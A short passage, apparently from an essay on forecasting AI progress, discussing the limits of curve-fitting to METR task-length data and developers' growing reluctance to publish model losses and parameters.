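Extending whichever curve fits best doesn't remove this uncertainty. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 to predict progress. The next model released did better than they had predicted. The essay accepts that exponential growth eventually levels off, but warns that it needn't do so around the time of the analysis.

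The loss has no such ceiling on task length, so it could be a useful check, but forecasters can't see it for most of the models that matter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published their loss curves and test results, including a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. By 2024, according to Sevilla, leading developers had become more reluctant to share details of their models, and Epoch AI often had to estimate even the computing power used to train them from hardware, benchmark scores and leaks. The losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, for example, are unpublished. Outsiders can measure the loss of any model with public parameters, as Huang and colleagues did, but the parameters of the most capable models are usually not public.
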